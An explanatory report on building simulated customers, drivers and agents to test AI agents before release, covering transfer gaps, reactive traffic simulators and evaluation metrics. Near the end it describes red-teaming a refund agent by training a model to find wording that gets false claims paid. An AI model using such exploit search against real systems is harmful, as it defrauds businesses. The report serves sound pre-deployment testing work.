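# Simulated human and agent populations as test beds for AI agents before release

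## What a simulated population is and how an agent is tested in one

A simulated population is a set of artificial people or software agents that developers build to see how others respond to an AI agent before real customers, drivers or traders encounter it. The agent under test is the one whose behaviour after release the developers want to predict. Each member of the population may be a few lines of code, a model fitted to records of past behaviour, or a language model playing a role.

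Suppose a shop lets an AI agent handle refunds. When a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, decides whether to ask for a photo, and pays or refuses. Sometimes it pays without proof, for example when the customer sounds upset and the order was cheap. Most people who write in are honest, so this costs the shop little. But customers talk to each other, and once enough of them know that an upset message about a cheap order gets a refund, some will start sending such messages about parcels that arrived intact.

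The shop is invented, but such products exist, and so do customers who make false refund claims. Amazon Web Services added three capabilities to its customer-service agents on 30 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Husain (2026) reported in *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster* that a café had accused a customer of using an AI-generated photo to claim a delivery refund.

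### Replay tests and reactive tests

The cheapest way to try out the refund agent is to feed it last month's claims. This is called a replay test. It uses recorded behaviour, so the other parties do not respond to what the new agent does. As soon as the new agent departs from the old routine, the recorded replies may no longer fit. Suppose a human clerk asked for a photo, and the customer attached one to the next message in the log. If the new agent asks about the packaging instead, the recorded customer still sends the photo.

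Driving researchers faced early on the problem of simulated populations that don't react to the agent being tested. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a benchmark built on 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. It can move the surrounding cars along their recorded paths, which recreates the scene almost perfectly while the test car does what the original driver did. Once the test car does something different, the simulation quickly becomes unrealistic. For example, if the test car brakes earlier than the human did, a recorded car behind it will drive straight into it.

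In a reactive test, the simulated parties respond to what the agent under test does. *Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation* (2022) also asks that simulated traffic react much as human drivers would. Many simulations are reactive but don't meet this stricter requirement. For agents that hold conversations, some kind of reactive test is hard to avoid, because each action depends on what the customer has just said. The InfoQ podcast *Simulation Can Tell You What Your Agents are Actually Doing* gives this as the reason to drop fixed reference answers for such agents.

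Replay is still useful in some cases. *DriveMLP* (2026) deliberately trains a driving policy against recorded traffic because its reward compares the learning car's path with the recorded expert's, and the expert's path is no longer a sensible reference if the other cars move differently. The refund shop can likewise replay past claims to check whether its agent misapplies the returns policy to them.

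Replaying logged claims cannot show what claims will come in after release. Suppose a month's log holds 1,000 claims, 40 of them false and worth $50 each, and the agent pays 30 of the 40. The replay test puts the monthly loss at $1,500. Six months after release, people have learned from one another which wording gets a false claim paid, and 400 claims a month are false. The agent, which has not been changed, pays 380 of them, so the monthly loss is now $19,000.

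### Three kinds of response

"Reactive" can describe three kinds of behaviour. The first is an immediate response, such as answering a question, sending the photo, losing patience or giving up. This requires no knowledge of the agent beyond its last message. The second is learning over repeated contact. For example, a customer whose last two claims went through without a photo stops taking photos, with no intent to cheat. The third is a strategic reaction, in which someone changes their behaviour because they have learned how the agent acts and can gain from it. For example, a person reads on a forum which wording gets claims paid, then files a claim for a parcel that arrived intact.

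A test can include lively immediate replies but neither of the other two. That would be the worst combination for the shop, because the conversations would look realistic but the loss estimate would be the same as in the replay.

Machine-learning theory calls the wider problem, in which a deployed model changes what it was predicting, performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a model that forecasts a student's success partly from the number of books at home, which leads families who find this out to buy books. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the effect with a "distribution map", D(θ), which takes a deployed model's parameters θ and returns the data that arise after people respond to the model. For the shop, θ is how the refund agent decides and D(θ) is the claims that follow. A replay test assumes that D(θ) equals last month's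 log whatever θ is. A simulated population is an attempt to estimate D(θ) before release, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how the simulated people were built.

### Hand-written rules and learned behaviour

The oldest way to build a simulated population is to write its rules by hand. In an agent-based model, many separate actors follow behavioural rules, and their interaction produces collective outcomes such as traffic jams or price crashes. The reactive cars in nuPlan work this way. Each car starts from a recorded position and speed and keeps to the centre of its lane, while a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model sets its acceleration from its own speed and the car ahead. The cars therefore slow down when the test car brakes, which removes false collisions and lets scenes run longer. Karnchanachari and colleagues applied the rule only to vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists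 still follow their recorded paths and do not react to the test car, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

A rule-based population for the refund shop might have each customer who gets a refund without proof tell two friends, each of whom files a false claim with some fixed probability. Anyone can read these rules and dispute them. But the modeller's choice of rules also determines the outcome. The loophole never spreads if customers don't tell their friends, and the shop goes bankrupt if the probability of a false claim is set high enough.

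The alternative is to learn the behaviour from data. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-driven cars in nuPlan with a trained model that predicts the movements of every other vehicle, and it updates the whole scene ten times a second. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a similar shift in dialogue research, from scripted users that work through a list of facts to convey, to neural networks trained on real conversations, and then to language models with a persona.

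A population learned from data picks up habits that nobody would think to write down. But the data usually come from before the agent's release, so they don't show how people will adapt to it. For example, they don't include drivers who later discover that a certain robotaxi always gives way, or customers who later try to get refunds from the shop by exploiting its agent.

### One turn of a simulated customer

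A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person who talks to the agent under test. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used customer-service test that includes retail tasks, is built around a simulated user.

The language model's instructions begin with a persona, Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad today and very brief. Her goal comes next. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both figures. Memory of earlier dealings would go here, but τ-bench supplies none, so each conversation starts afresh. The program then adds the conversation so far, including the agent's latest message but not its database look-ups, which a customer could not see. The model generates Mei's next message from this text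 with some randomness, so a second run from the same start takes a different course. The agent replies, the program adds the reply to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the simulated user issues a stop signal.

*T1-Bench* (2026) still uses this arrangement, with one language model as the customer and another as the assistant with its tools.

A tester can easily turn Mei Davis into a refund hunter by changing the goal to getting money back for an undamaged parcel and adding the memory that a friend was paid last week without a photo. This usefully tests how the agent handles a dishonest customer, but the tester has supplied the strategic reaction by hand, just as the rule-writer did. The test doesn't show whether simulated customers would find the loophole unprompted about as often as real ones, which is much harder to determine.

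Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, distinguish simulated people made by prompting a model from those made by training it on personal descriptions, example dialogues or reward signals. They doubt that either method captures how people decide. A model can sound like a voter or a patient and still choose differently from one when incentives change. They also argue that much human behaviour depends less on conversation than on surroundings such as prices, ranking systems and the chance of an audit. In the refund shop, for example, customers cannot share tips if the simulated world has no forum, review site or group chat, however lifelike the customers are.

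### Memory, reflection and planning

Most later work starts from the design in *Generative Agents*, in which Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) put 25 characters into Smallville, a small town in a game world, and had a language model, GPT-3.5, decide what each of them did. Every character began as one paragraph of description, which the program split into separate memories.

From then on each character kept a memory stream, a list of plain-language records with the time of creation and of last use. A prompt could not hold the whole list, so the program scored every record before each decision:

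score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by 0.5% with each game hour since the record was last used, leaving about 89% after a day and 43% after a week. For importance, the language model rates each event from 1 to 10 when it happens; tidying a room got 2 and asking someone out got 8. Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the present situation, using the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two. The program rescales all three scores from 0 to 1, adds them with equal weight, and puts as many of the top-scoring records in the prompt as will fit. If the refund agent asked a simulated shopper with this memory system for a photo, the shopper would probably recall the claim that went through without one.

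Characters with only raw records to draw on made shallow choices. One student, asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, named the neighbour he passed most often. The program therefore included a reflection step. Whenever the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, roughly two or three times a day, the program gave the model the latest 100 records and asked it for three questions that could be answered from them. It then retrieved evidence on each question and stored the conclusions as new memories. With reflection, the same student chose a classmate who shared his interest in research.

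Planning kept the days coherent. Without a plan, a model that picked the next plausible action would have the student eat lunch three times. The model drafted each day in five to eight blocks, then divided these into hours and then into stretches of five to fifteen minutes. At every step it also decided whether to change the plan because of something the character had just seen.

Smallville is relevant to the refund shop because news spread in it. One character started out intending to throw a Valentine's Day party, and two game days later 13 of the 25 characters knew about it, including the host. Of the 12 who had heard about it, five came. Four of the others said they would like to go but made no plan to.

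Park and colleagues tested whether the characters were believable and did not compare them with what real people do. One hundred evaluators ranked answers that the characters gave in interviews. They ranked the full design above versions without some or all of the memory, and above crowdworkers writing in character. The characters were also too agreeable. The party's host hardly ever turned down a suggestion, and she gradually took on other people's interests. Customers this agreeable are poorly suited to testing an agent when the main risk is that people will take advantage of it.

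### How a run is scored

Yao and colleagues score the refund agent's conversation mainly by checking the shop's database after it ends. They write each task so that the policy permits exactly one final state. The agent scores 1 if the database matches that state and the agent's messages contain the required facts, here the two sums of money that Mei Davis asked about, and 0 otherwise. This method is quick and requires little judgment, but it misses some faults. For example, an agent that issues the return without asking for confirmation has broken the policy but can still score 1.

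Because two runs of the same task differ, one success says little about reliability. τ-bench therefore reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts. With c successes in n runs of a task, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over tasks, where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k runs out of n. An agent that succeeds in six runs out of eight has a pass^1 of 75% and a pass^4 of only 21%. For a refund agent that handles thousands of claims, the second figure is the more sobering one. Neither says how many dishonest customers will show up, since the tester fixed the mix of customers when writing the tasks.

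In other tests, the simulated user must both behave like a real user and judge the agent's work as one would. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, study work such as building web apps, where the simulated user looks at what the agent has made and either asks for changes or accepts it. A simulator can sound natural and still approve something broken. To test whether existing checks catch flaws in simulators, the researchers altered simulated users in ten ways, for instance by telling them to accept faulty work or to favour one agent. Three existing methods caught five or six of the ten, and their combined scores rated the users who accepted broken work above the unaltered ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulators with 451 real participants on both behaviour and judgement, and found the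 model judges too generous.

Another reason for the refund shop not to rely on its simulated customers' judgment is that a customer who has just received a refund for an undamaged parcel will be very satisfied with the service.

### Who uses simulated populations in 2026

Software teams use simulated users to help decide whether an agent is ready for release. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* describes a system that gives each simulated user one of five types of goal and one of five styles of pursuing it. The system sorts the agent's failures into ten categories and uses the results in automated decisions about whether to release a new version. Developers also train agents against simulated users, as Zhou and colleagues note, so a flaw in the simulator can affect the agent itself as well as its test results. Banks are replacing human test subjects with synthetic consumers, and Wright (2026)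 warns in *Banks Send in the Clones* that this faster testing may weaken governance.

The best-funded example is Simile, a company in Palo Alto. Joon Sung Park, who led the Smallville work, founded it with two of his co-authors and a fourth partner. In July 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026). Simile sells digital twins, which are simulated people each built from one real person's earlier answers or records. It started with two-hour interviews of 1,000 people and has since added data from a few million more. Clients choose a population on a web page, ask it questions, and pay partly by the number of twins. The pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 twins to find out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile says these twins are based on 2.9 million responses across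 more than 200 behavioural scenarios. It also says its answers are 85% to 99% accurate, but Dina (2026) points out in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* that this figure is the company's own.

Most of this business is survey research, in which a twin hears about a product or message and immediately gives its opinion. Park told the newspaper that he plans "dynamic simulations" that follow the twins over time, for example through a week of using a product. Simile describes a further step, in which simulated customers, competitors and partners respond to one another. A shop that wants to test its refund agent would need at least that level of interaction.

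## What simulation can prove about people who react

When the refund shop tests its agent on simulated customers, the agent can fail more or less often than it does after release. This difference in failure rate is the transfer gap.

Let F(θ, P) be the share of conversations that end in failure when an agent with parameters θ meets a population P. For the shop, a failure is a refund paid on a false claim. The simulation measures F(θ, S), where S is the simulated population. After release, the failure rate is F(θ, P(θ)), where P(θ) is the real population once people have had time to respond to this agent.

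transfer gap = |F(θ, S) − F(θ, P(θ))|

θ appears twice in the second term because people respond to the agent, as in the distribution map D(θ). Suppose 2% of conversations contain a false claim and the agent grants 30% of those. The failure rate is 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6% of all conversations. If people hear that the agent grants false claims, and such claims rise to 20% of conversations, the failure rate becomes 6% even though the agent hasn't changed. A simulation that copied last month's customers perfectly would still predict 0.6%, which is 5.4 percentage points too low.

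The gap can therefore have two causes. The simulated customers may not behave like today's customers, and the customers the agent faces later may behave differently from today's. Comparing the simulation with last month's log tests only for the first cause.

### How small errors add up over a conversation

The gap has a mathematical limit, which depends on how closely simulated replies match real ones. The usual measure is total variation distance. If this distance is 0.02, the probability of any type of reply, however the type is defined, differs by at most two percentage points between simulation and reality. Let ε be the largest such distance over all possible conversation histories.

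Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the limit for any decision-maker tested in an imperfect model of its environment. Their proof follows the overlap, meaning the probability that the real and simulated processes have in common. For the refund agent it runs like this:

1. Before the customer has written anything, the overlap is 1.
2. Each time the customer replies, at least a share 1 − ε of the overlap survives, because real and simulated customers with the same history behind them agree on at least that much probability.
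3. The agent's own messages cost nothing, since the same agent answers in both cases.
4. After T customer replies, the overlap is at least (1 − ε)^T.

Real and simulated failure rates can differ only through the part that no longer overlaps, so

transfer gap ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T

With ε = 0.02 and 20 turns, the limit is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a simpler version that multiplies ε by the number of turns and caps the result at 100%, which gives 40% here. At 50 turns, the simpler limit reaches 100%, while the tighter one is 64%.

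Lobel and Parr construct an example that reaches the tighter limit, so nobody can improve on it without further assumptions. In the shop, an equivalent example could be a certain wording that always gets a false claim paid. Simulated customers never use it, but real customers have a 2% chance of using it at each turn. The simulation then shows no failures, while 33% of real 20-turn conversations end in one.

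The formula gives only the worst case, and most gaps will be much smaller. If real customers differ from simulated ones only by making more typing errors, and the agent ignores typing errors, the gap is zero whatever ε is. When word spread in the example above, the customers' first messages changed by 18 percentage points, but the failure rate rose by only 5.4 because the agent still refused most false claims. To guarantee a gap below one percentage point over 20 turns, the shop would need an ε of about 0.0005, which is very demanding.

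One way to relax the requirement is to use the simulator's average error instead of its worst, so that a few strange histories no longer spoil the result. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a limit of this kind for dialogue agents in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*. When the score adds up over the turns, the possible error grows with the square of the conversation's length, because a wrong reply early on affects every later turn. But the average is taken over real people's conversations with the agent under test, and the shop doesn't have any before release.

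### How far simulated replies are from real ones

An ε of 0.02 is optimistic for current simulated users. At that ε, no classifier could correctly identify more than 67% of 20-turn conversations with the same agent, given equal numbers of real and simulated ones. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a classifier that uses 19 features of customer behavior. It was right 98.8% of the time on retail conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with DeepSeek-V3.1 playing the customers.

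Human judges are easier to fool. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw a real and a simulated dialogue for the same user profile and tried to pick the real one. They were right over 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, when the model had been trained specifically to simulate users. Similarly, in *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators mistook the simulated programmer working with a coding agent for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments.

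A simulator can pass this kind of test and still have a large ε. The judge compares one pair of conversations at a time, while the shop needs to know how often customers behave a certain way. Suppose 20% of real customers make false claims, only 2% of simulated ones do, and the conversations are otherwise alike. A judge who couldn't spot false claims would pick out the real conversation 50% of the time, and one who spotted every false claim would do so only 59% of the time, because in most pairs neither customer makes a false claim.

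Classifiers detect differences, such as punctuation, that may not affect refunds. Other checks miss important differences. Zhou and colleagues found that all three existing methods they examined failed to detect a simulated user's favouritism towards one agent, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

The gap between real and simulated people therefore has to be measured, by giving both the same agent and comparing the failure rates. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* made this comparison on τ-bench and found that simulated users created an "easy mode" in which agents succeeded more often than with real people.

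### Why more runs do not help

The shop can run only a limited number of simulated conversations, so it also has to allow for chance. If each conversation has a probability p of a severe failure, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom reported series of operations without a death as if the risk were zero.

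If 10,000 simulated conversations produce no severe failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.03% on the severe failure rate. A shop with a million conversations a month could still have 300 severe failures. The rule assumes the conversations are independent. If the shop ran 100 personas 100 times each, and failures depend mainly on the persona, it has in effect tested 100 customers and the limit is closer to 3%.

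All of this concerns the simulated population. To say anything about real customers, the shop has to add the transfer gap:

real failure rate ≤ 3/n + transfer gap

With 10,000 runs and a worst-case gap of 33%, the real failure rate could be as high as 33%. Ten million runs would reduce the uncertainty from sampling to 0.00003%, but the upper limit on the real failure rate would still be 33%.

More simulation runs can even mislead, as Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) show in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* In their example, 40% of real students can answer a test question, compared with 60% of simulated students. With a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include the true 40%. By about 18 answers, it has narrowed around 60% and no longer includes 40%.

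Their remedy is to limit the number of simulated answers. They take questions that people have already answered and find the largest number of simulated answers at which the interval still usually contains the human result. From this they estimate how many real respondents a model is worth. On opinion questions, GPT-4o was the best of eight models, worth about 58 people. On middle-school mathematics, every model was worth around 20 people or fewer. Newer models may do better, but the method would still need human answers to similar questions. For the refund shop, the nearest equivalent would be a record of how customers responded to several earlier agents.

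### Why a new agent needs a new measurement

Suppose the shop compares simulated and real customers under its old agent and finds them very close. The old agent always asked for a photo, so the log contains no customer who was paid without one. The new agent will pay customers without a photo every day, and whatever the simulator does in those cases is a guess.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the limit for simulators learned from data. It has an extra term that weakens the guarantee as the tested agent's choices diverge from those of the agent that collected the data.

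*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a common way of training simulated users makes this worse. Developers label each logged conversation by how it ended, such as "bought" or "left frustrated", and train the simulator to produce a customer who fits the label. For example, suppose a shopping agent can recommend two products, and customers buy the first 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of the logged conversations are labeled "bought". A new agent always recommends the first product, and real sales rise to 80%. The simulator still predicts 50%, because it assigns the label "bought" to half of its customers before the conversation starts.

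The same error can cause customers' reactions to an old agent's faults to be mistaken for personality traits. Zhou and colleagues tested this by recording a user's dissatisfaction with the original agent as a lasting trait. The simulated user kept criticising a new agent even though it had met every requirement.

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose training simulators only on traits customers have before the conversation, such as low patience, or letting the simulated customer's mood change turn by turn in response to what the agent has done. Either change removes the error in the example. But their analysis assumes that a real customer's reply depends only on the conversation up to that point. That leaves out strategic reactions, so a simulator that is accurate at release can become inaccurate once customers learn how the agent acts. Economists call this the Lucas critique. *Evidence-Based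 Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains that people notice a change in policy and adjust, so responses estimated from past data no longer hold.

Evidence from deployments is rare. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulator's results with what happened when a large retailer introduced two new policies for ordering stock. The simulator replays past demand, prices and delivery times, and recalculates orders and stock levels. The first policy went live in a year-long randomised trial covering about 20,000 products. The simulated figures were closer to the real ones for products that ran under the new policy than for those left under the old one. Some of that difference is unsurprising, because the second group's simulated orders followed the new policy while its real orders followed the old one.

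The trial also directly tested the replay's assumption that demand and delivery times don't react to the ordering policy. If that were true, they should have been the same in both groups of products, but they differed slightly, by more than chance would explain.

Still, the simulator was useful. The researchers trained one forecasting model on simulated data from the new policy and another of the same design on real data from earlier policies. In the second deployment, which covered about 100,000 products, the simulator-trained model's forecasts of incoming stock one week ahead were off by 12.7% on average, against 25.6% for the model trained on real data. In the first deployment its advantage was only one to three percentage points, and the error ranges overlapped. So approximate data about the new policy can be more useful than real data about earlier ones. Shoppers, however, have much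 more to gain from learning how a retailer pays refunds than from learning how it orders its stock.

### One agent, several possible outcomes

The same agent may lead to several populations, although the notation P(θ) suggests only one. Whether someone tries a false claim depends partly on how many others have tried it and posted about it. Suppose that when false claims make up less than 8% of conversations, tips about them are hard to find and the share falls back to 2%. Above 8%, anyone who searches for the shop's name finds a tip, and the share climbs to 20% and stays there.

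False-claim levels of 2% and 20% are both equilibria, meaning each level produces the behaviour that maintains it. The shop pays false claims in 0.6% of conversations at the first and 6% at the second.

A simulation that starts with last month's customers will stay at 2% false claims and never show the other outcome. In reality, one popular video could push false claims to 10% for a month, and they would keep rising to 20% even after people had forgotten the video. The shop should therefore start its simulation from several levels of false claims and report each result separately. If half the runs ended at 0.6% and half at 6%, the average of 3.3% would not match any of them.

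The formula for the transfer gap doesn't help once customers influence each other, because the relevant history then includes everyone's conversations and T counts all the replies in them. With ε = 0.02, the limit it gives passes 99% after 228 replies, or about a dozen conversations. A modest mistake about how people share tips can also change the answer completely. For example, if tips become easy to find once false claims reach 1.5%, the shop's rate of false claims can't stay at 2%.

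Retraining a shop's agent on fresh data may not get the shop out of a bad equilibrium. Suppose the agent starts to demand a photo with every claim for a broken item. Honest customers who have thrown the item away stop writing in, so most of the remaining claims without a photo are false, and the data now seem to justify the demand. *Performative Prediction* (2023) calls a model stable if it is the best choice for the data that its own use produces, and notes that a better model may still exist.

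### Typical customers and the most damaging one

A population built to resemble real customers shows how the agent does on average. To find out how badly the agent could do, a tester can keep it fixed and search for the opponent behaviour that gains the most from it. The most an opponent can gain is called the agent's exploitability.

In poker, these two ways of testing give very different results. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) examined leading programs from an annual computer competition. Matches among that year's top three were all decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Lisý and Bowling then wrote an opponent that has access to a program's strategy. Each time the program acts, the opponent updates the probability that the program holds each possible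 pair of cards, then chooses the bet with the highest expected gain. Although this opponent looks only one move ahead, the leading programs lost several big blinds per hand to it, more than the 0.75 they would have lost by folding every hand immediately.

*DeepStack* (2017) notes that poker programs can tie with each other and yet differ vastly in how exploitable they are. Go programs stronger than any human have also lost to opponents trained to find their weaknesses.

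A search can fail to find a weakness that exists. Lisý and Bowling tested their search on a program that calls every bet, from which a perfect opponent would win about 50 big blinds per hand. The searching opponent won nothing when it could only call or fold, 34 when it could also make large bets, and 49 when it had to save those bets for the last two rounds. A search against the refund agent that only varies the wording would likewise miss the customer who opens five accounts.

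Nobody can compute the best possible opponent in large games, so *Approximate exploitability* (2020) trains an opponent by reinforcement learning. The amount of training the opponent needs to beat the agent roughly indicates how hard the agent is to exploit. The shop could similarly train a language model, rewarding it for every false claim the agent pays.

Suppose the search finds a wording that works 95% of the time. If 20% of conversations contain a false claim and all of them use that wording, the agent pays a false claim in 19% of conversations, compared with 6% in the earlier calculation. The search can't measure the 20%, which depends on how many people hear about the wording and are willing to use it. The shop can get around that uncertainty only by limiting the loss directly. If its payment software stops all refunds without a photo once they reach $5,000 in a month, false claims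 of that kind can't cost more than $5,000 a month, however customers react.

### Failures found and failures not found

When a simulated customer gets money from the real agent for an undamaged parcel, the shop can read the conversation and have an employee send the agent the same messages. The employee may find that the simulation caused the failure, perhaps because the customer wrote something no person would write or because the simulated database returned the wrong order. If the agent pays again, the shop has found a real fault, however realistic or unrealistic the rest of the simulated population was. It still doesn't know how often the fault will occur.

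When no simulated customer gets such a refund, the strength of that evidence depends on the population. The agent may be sound, or no customer may have tried the right wording. Medical researchers face the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns reviewers not to conclude from zero recorded events that a treatment is harmless, and tells them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The refund shop should ask whether any of its simulated customers were looking for a loophole, and whether the simulation ran long enough for a customer who found one to tell the others.

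## Simulators of traffic, markets, platforms and online societies checked against data

Some simulations model a whole system, such as a city's traffic, a stock exchange or a social network. Their builders can rarely check each simulated person against a real one, so they check collective patterns, such as how often cars collide, how much prices swing and who replies to whom. A model can reproduce these patterns without correctly predicting how people will respond to a new agent.

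### How calibration works

Calibration means adjusting a model's unknown numbers until its output matches the data. If the refund shop's old agent asked every customer for a photo, the shop could calibrate a model of its customers like this:

1. Write the customers' rules and list the numbers nobody knows, such as the share of customers willing to make a false claim.
2. Choose patterns in the records that the model should reproduce, such as the share of claims that are false each month.
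3. Run the model many times with each candidate set of numbers, because chance makes the runs differ.
4. Keep the numbers that bring the output closest to the records.
5. Test the result on records left out of the fitting, such as a later month.

Suppose 2% of the claims made to a shop are false every month, and the shop's old agent pays one false claim in ten. One modeller assumes that a fixed 2% of claims come from habitual cheats. Another assumes that more people cheat when they are more likely to be paid, so that the share of false claims is always a fifth of the probability that a false claim is paid. A fifth of 10% is 2%, so both models fit every month, including the months left out for step 5. If the shop then brings in an agent that pays half of all false claims, the first model predicts that 2% of claims will still be false, while the second predicts 10%.

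Modellers call this problem equifinality. More records from the old agent can't solve it, because the chance of getting paid never changed. The shop would have to change that chance, for instance by dropping the photo requirement for a random group of customers for a few weeks. Even then, the test would miss any reaction that takes longer to spread.

### Replayed and reactive traffic

Driving researchers have a lot of data and have tried several kinds of simulated driver on the same scenes. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes opposite faults in two of them. Replayed cars seem much more aggressive than real drivers because they stay on their recorded path whatever other road users do. Cars that follow a formula such as the Intelligent Driver Model are too accommodating.

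*nuPlan-R* shows another weakness of the formula. The collision rate with the test car was 2.33% for rule-driven cars, 1.45% for learned ones and 1.53% for replayed ones. A rule-driven car responds only to the car directly ahead, so it doesn't brake for one coming from the side.

The choice of simulated drivers can change how a driving program scores. *CaRL* (2025) rates programs out of 100 in both replayed and rule-driven traffic. One program, Diffusion Planner, scored 90 in replayed traffic and 83 in rule-driven traffic, while the CaRL program scored 91.3 and 90.6. The gap between them was about one point in replayed traffic and almost eight in rule-driven traffic.

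The human driver's recorded path scored 93.5 among the replayed cars but 80.3 among the rule-driven ones, because the human had responded sensibly to cars that were now behaving differently. All of these scores come from simulation, so they can't show which kind of traffic better predicts performance on real roads.

### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

In 2023, the robotaxi company Waymo opened the Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public contest in simulating traffic. Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, with up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians in each scene. The score measures how probable the real eight seconds were, based on the 32 simulations.

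To score one car's speed, the scoring program sorts all the car's simulated speeds, from 80 moments in each of 32 runs, into bands. For each moment of the real recording, it finds the share of simulated speeds in the same band as the real speed. The car's speed score is the geometric mean of these shares. If the share is 40% for half of the moments and 10% for the other half, the score is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. The program scores acceleration, turning, distance to the nearest object, time to collision, distance to the road edge, collisions and leaving the road the same way, then takes a weighted average of all the scores. According to Waymo, the 2025 version also counts traffic-light violations.

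Even the recording can't score 1. For example, a car that spent half its time in each of two speed bands would score 0.5 for speed against its own recording, so the scores need reference points. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists 2025 scores of 0.833 for the recording and 0.399 for cars that simply keep their last speed and direction. The best model in its table, SMART-R1, scores 0.786, which is 89% of the way from the lower score to the higher. The rule-based simulator SUMO scored 0.653 on the 2024 version, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

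The top scores are now rising very slowly. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, report a realism score of 0.787 for a model they trained with that score as its reward, and the next three models in their table are within 0.003 of it. They warn that the scores may have levelled off partly because of flaws in the metric. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is not holding formal contests in 2026, although the leaderboards remain open.

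In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse points out that collisions and road departures make up half of the score and that the recordings contain labelling errors. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% a road departure, far more than ordinary driving would produce. Cornelisse then scored an imaginary driver that matched the recordings exactly except that it never crashed or left the road. It got only 0.72, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. Simulators may therefore have to reproduce errors in the data to close some of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

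A higher score also doesn't guarantee better driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model that imitates human drivers scored 0.755. Drivers trained mainly by practising against copies of themselves scored 0.725, yet they collided less and completed more of their journeys.

### When the simulator loses control of the test car

The challenge has a bigger gap for someone testing a new agent, because each entrant supplies the programs for both the test car and the traffic around it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *ReactSim-Bench* that this is a problem because a model in charge of every car can coordinate them to avoid each other. Montali and colleagues suggested adding a test car that entrants don't control.

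*Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tested the traffic model TrafficBots V1.5 by making the test car repeat what the human driver had done, instead of letting the model control it. In 24.8% of 4,393 scenes, the realism score fell by more than 0.05, either for the whole scene or for the surrounding traffic alone. A drop of 0.05 was as large as the gap between TrafficBots and the leaderboard's top model at the time.

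In one of these scenes, a traffic light turns yellow and the human driver stops. When the model controls every car, the test car drives through the junction without slowing. If the test car instead stops as the human did, the simulated car behind it fails to brake and hits it. Schofield and colleagues point out that a driving program trained in such traffic would learn not to stop at junctions.

The test car in that experiment only did what a person had done in the same place, but a new agent will often do something else. Zhang and colleagues therefore built 2,636 scenes in which the test car turns a different way, changes lane or drives at a different speed, in ways that reasonable drivers could handle. Replayed traffic collided with the car in 83% of them. They selected scenes where a conflict was likely, so this figure doesn't measure how often replay fails in ordinary tests.

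There is also no recording of how people would have responded to these altered cars, so the benchmark counts faults, such as collisions the simulated driver caused, driving off the road, driving against traffic and physically impossible manoeuvres. It can detect a simulated driver who fails to brake, but not one who gives way far too readily.

All of these simulations last about eight seconds, and no simulated driver has met the test car before. So they cover only drivers' immediate responses, not how drivers might gradually learn to take advantage of a cautious robotaxi.

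A tester can add pushier drivers manually. Lu and colleagues built simulated drivers with adjustable preferences for safety, keeping to the road, speed and acceleration. Such drivers also need checking. When the researchers adjusted an early version to drive more slowly, 76% of the adjusted cars stalled. Even with a version that works, the tester has to guess how pushy real drivers will become.

### Traders who respond to an order

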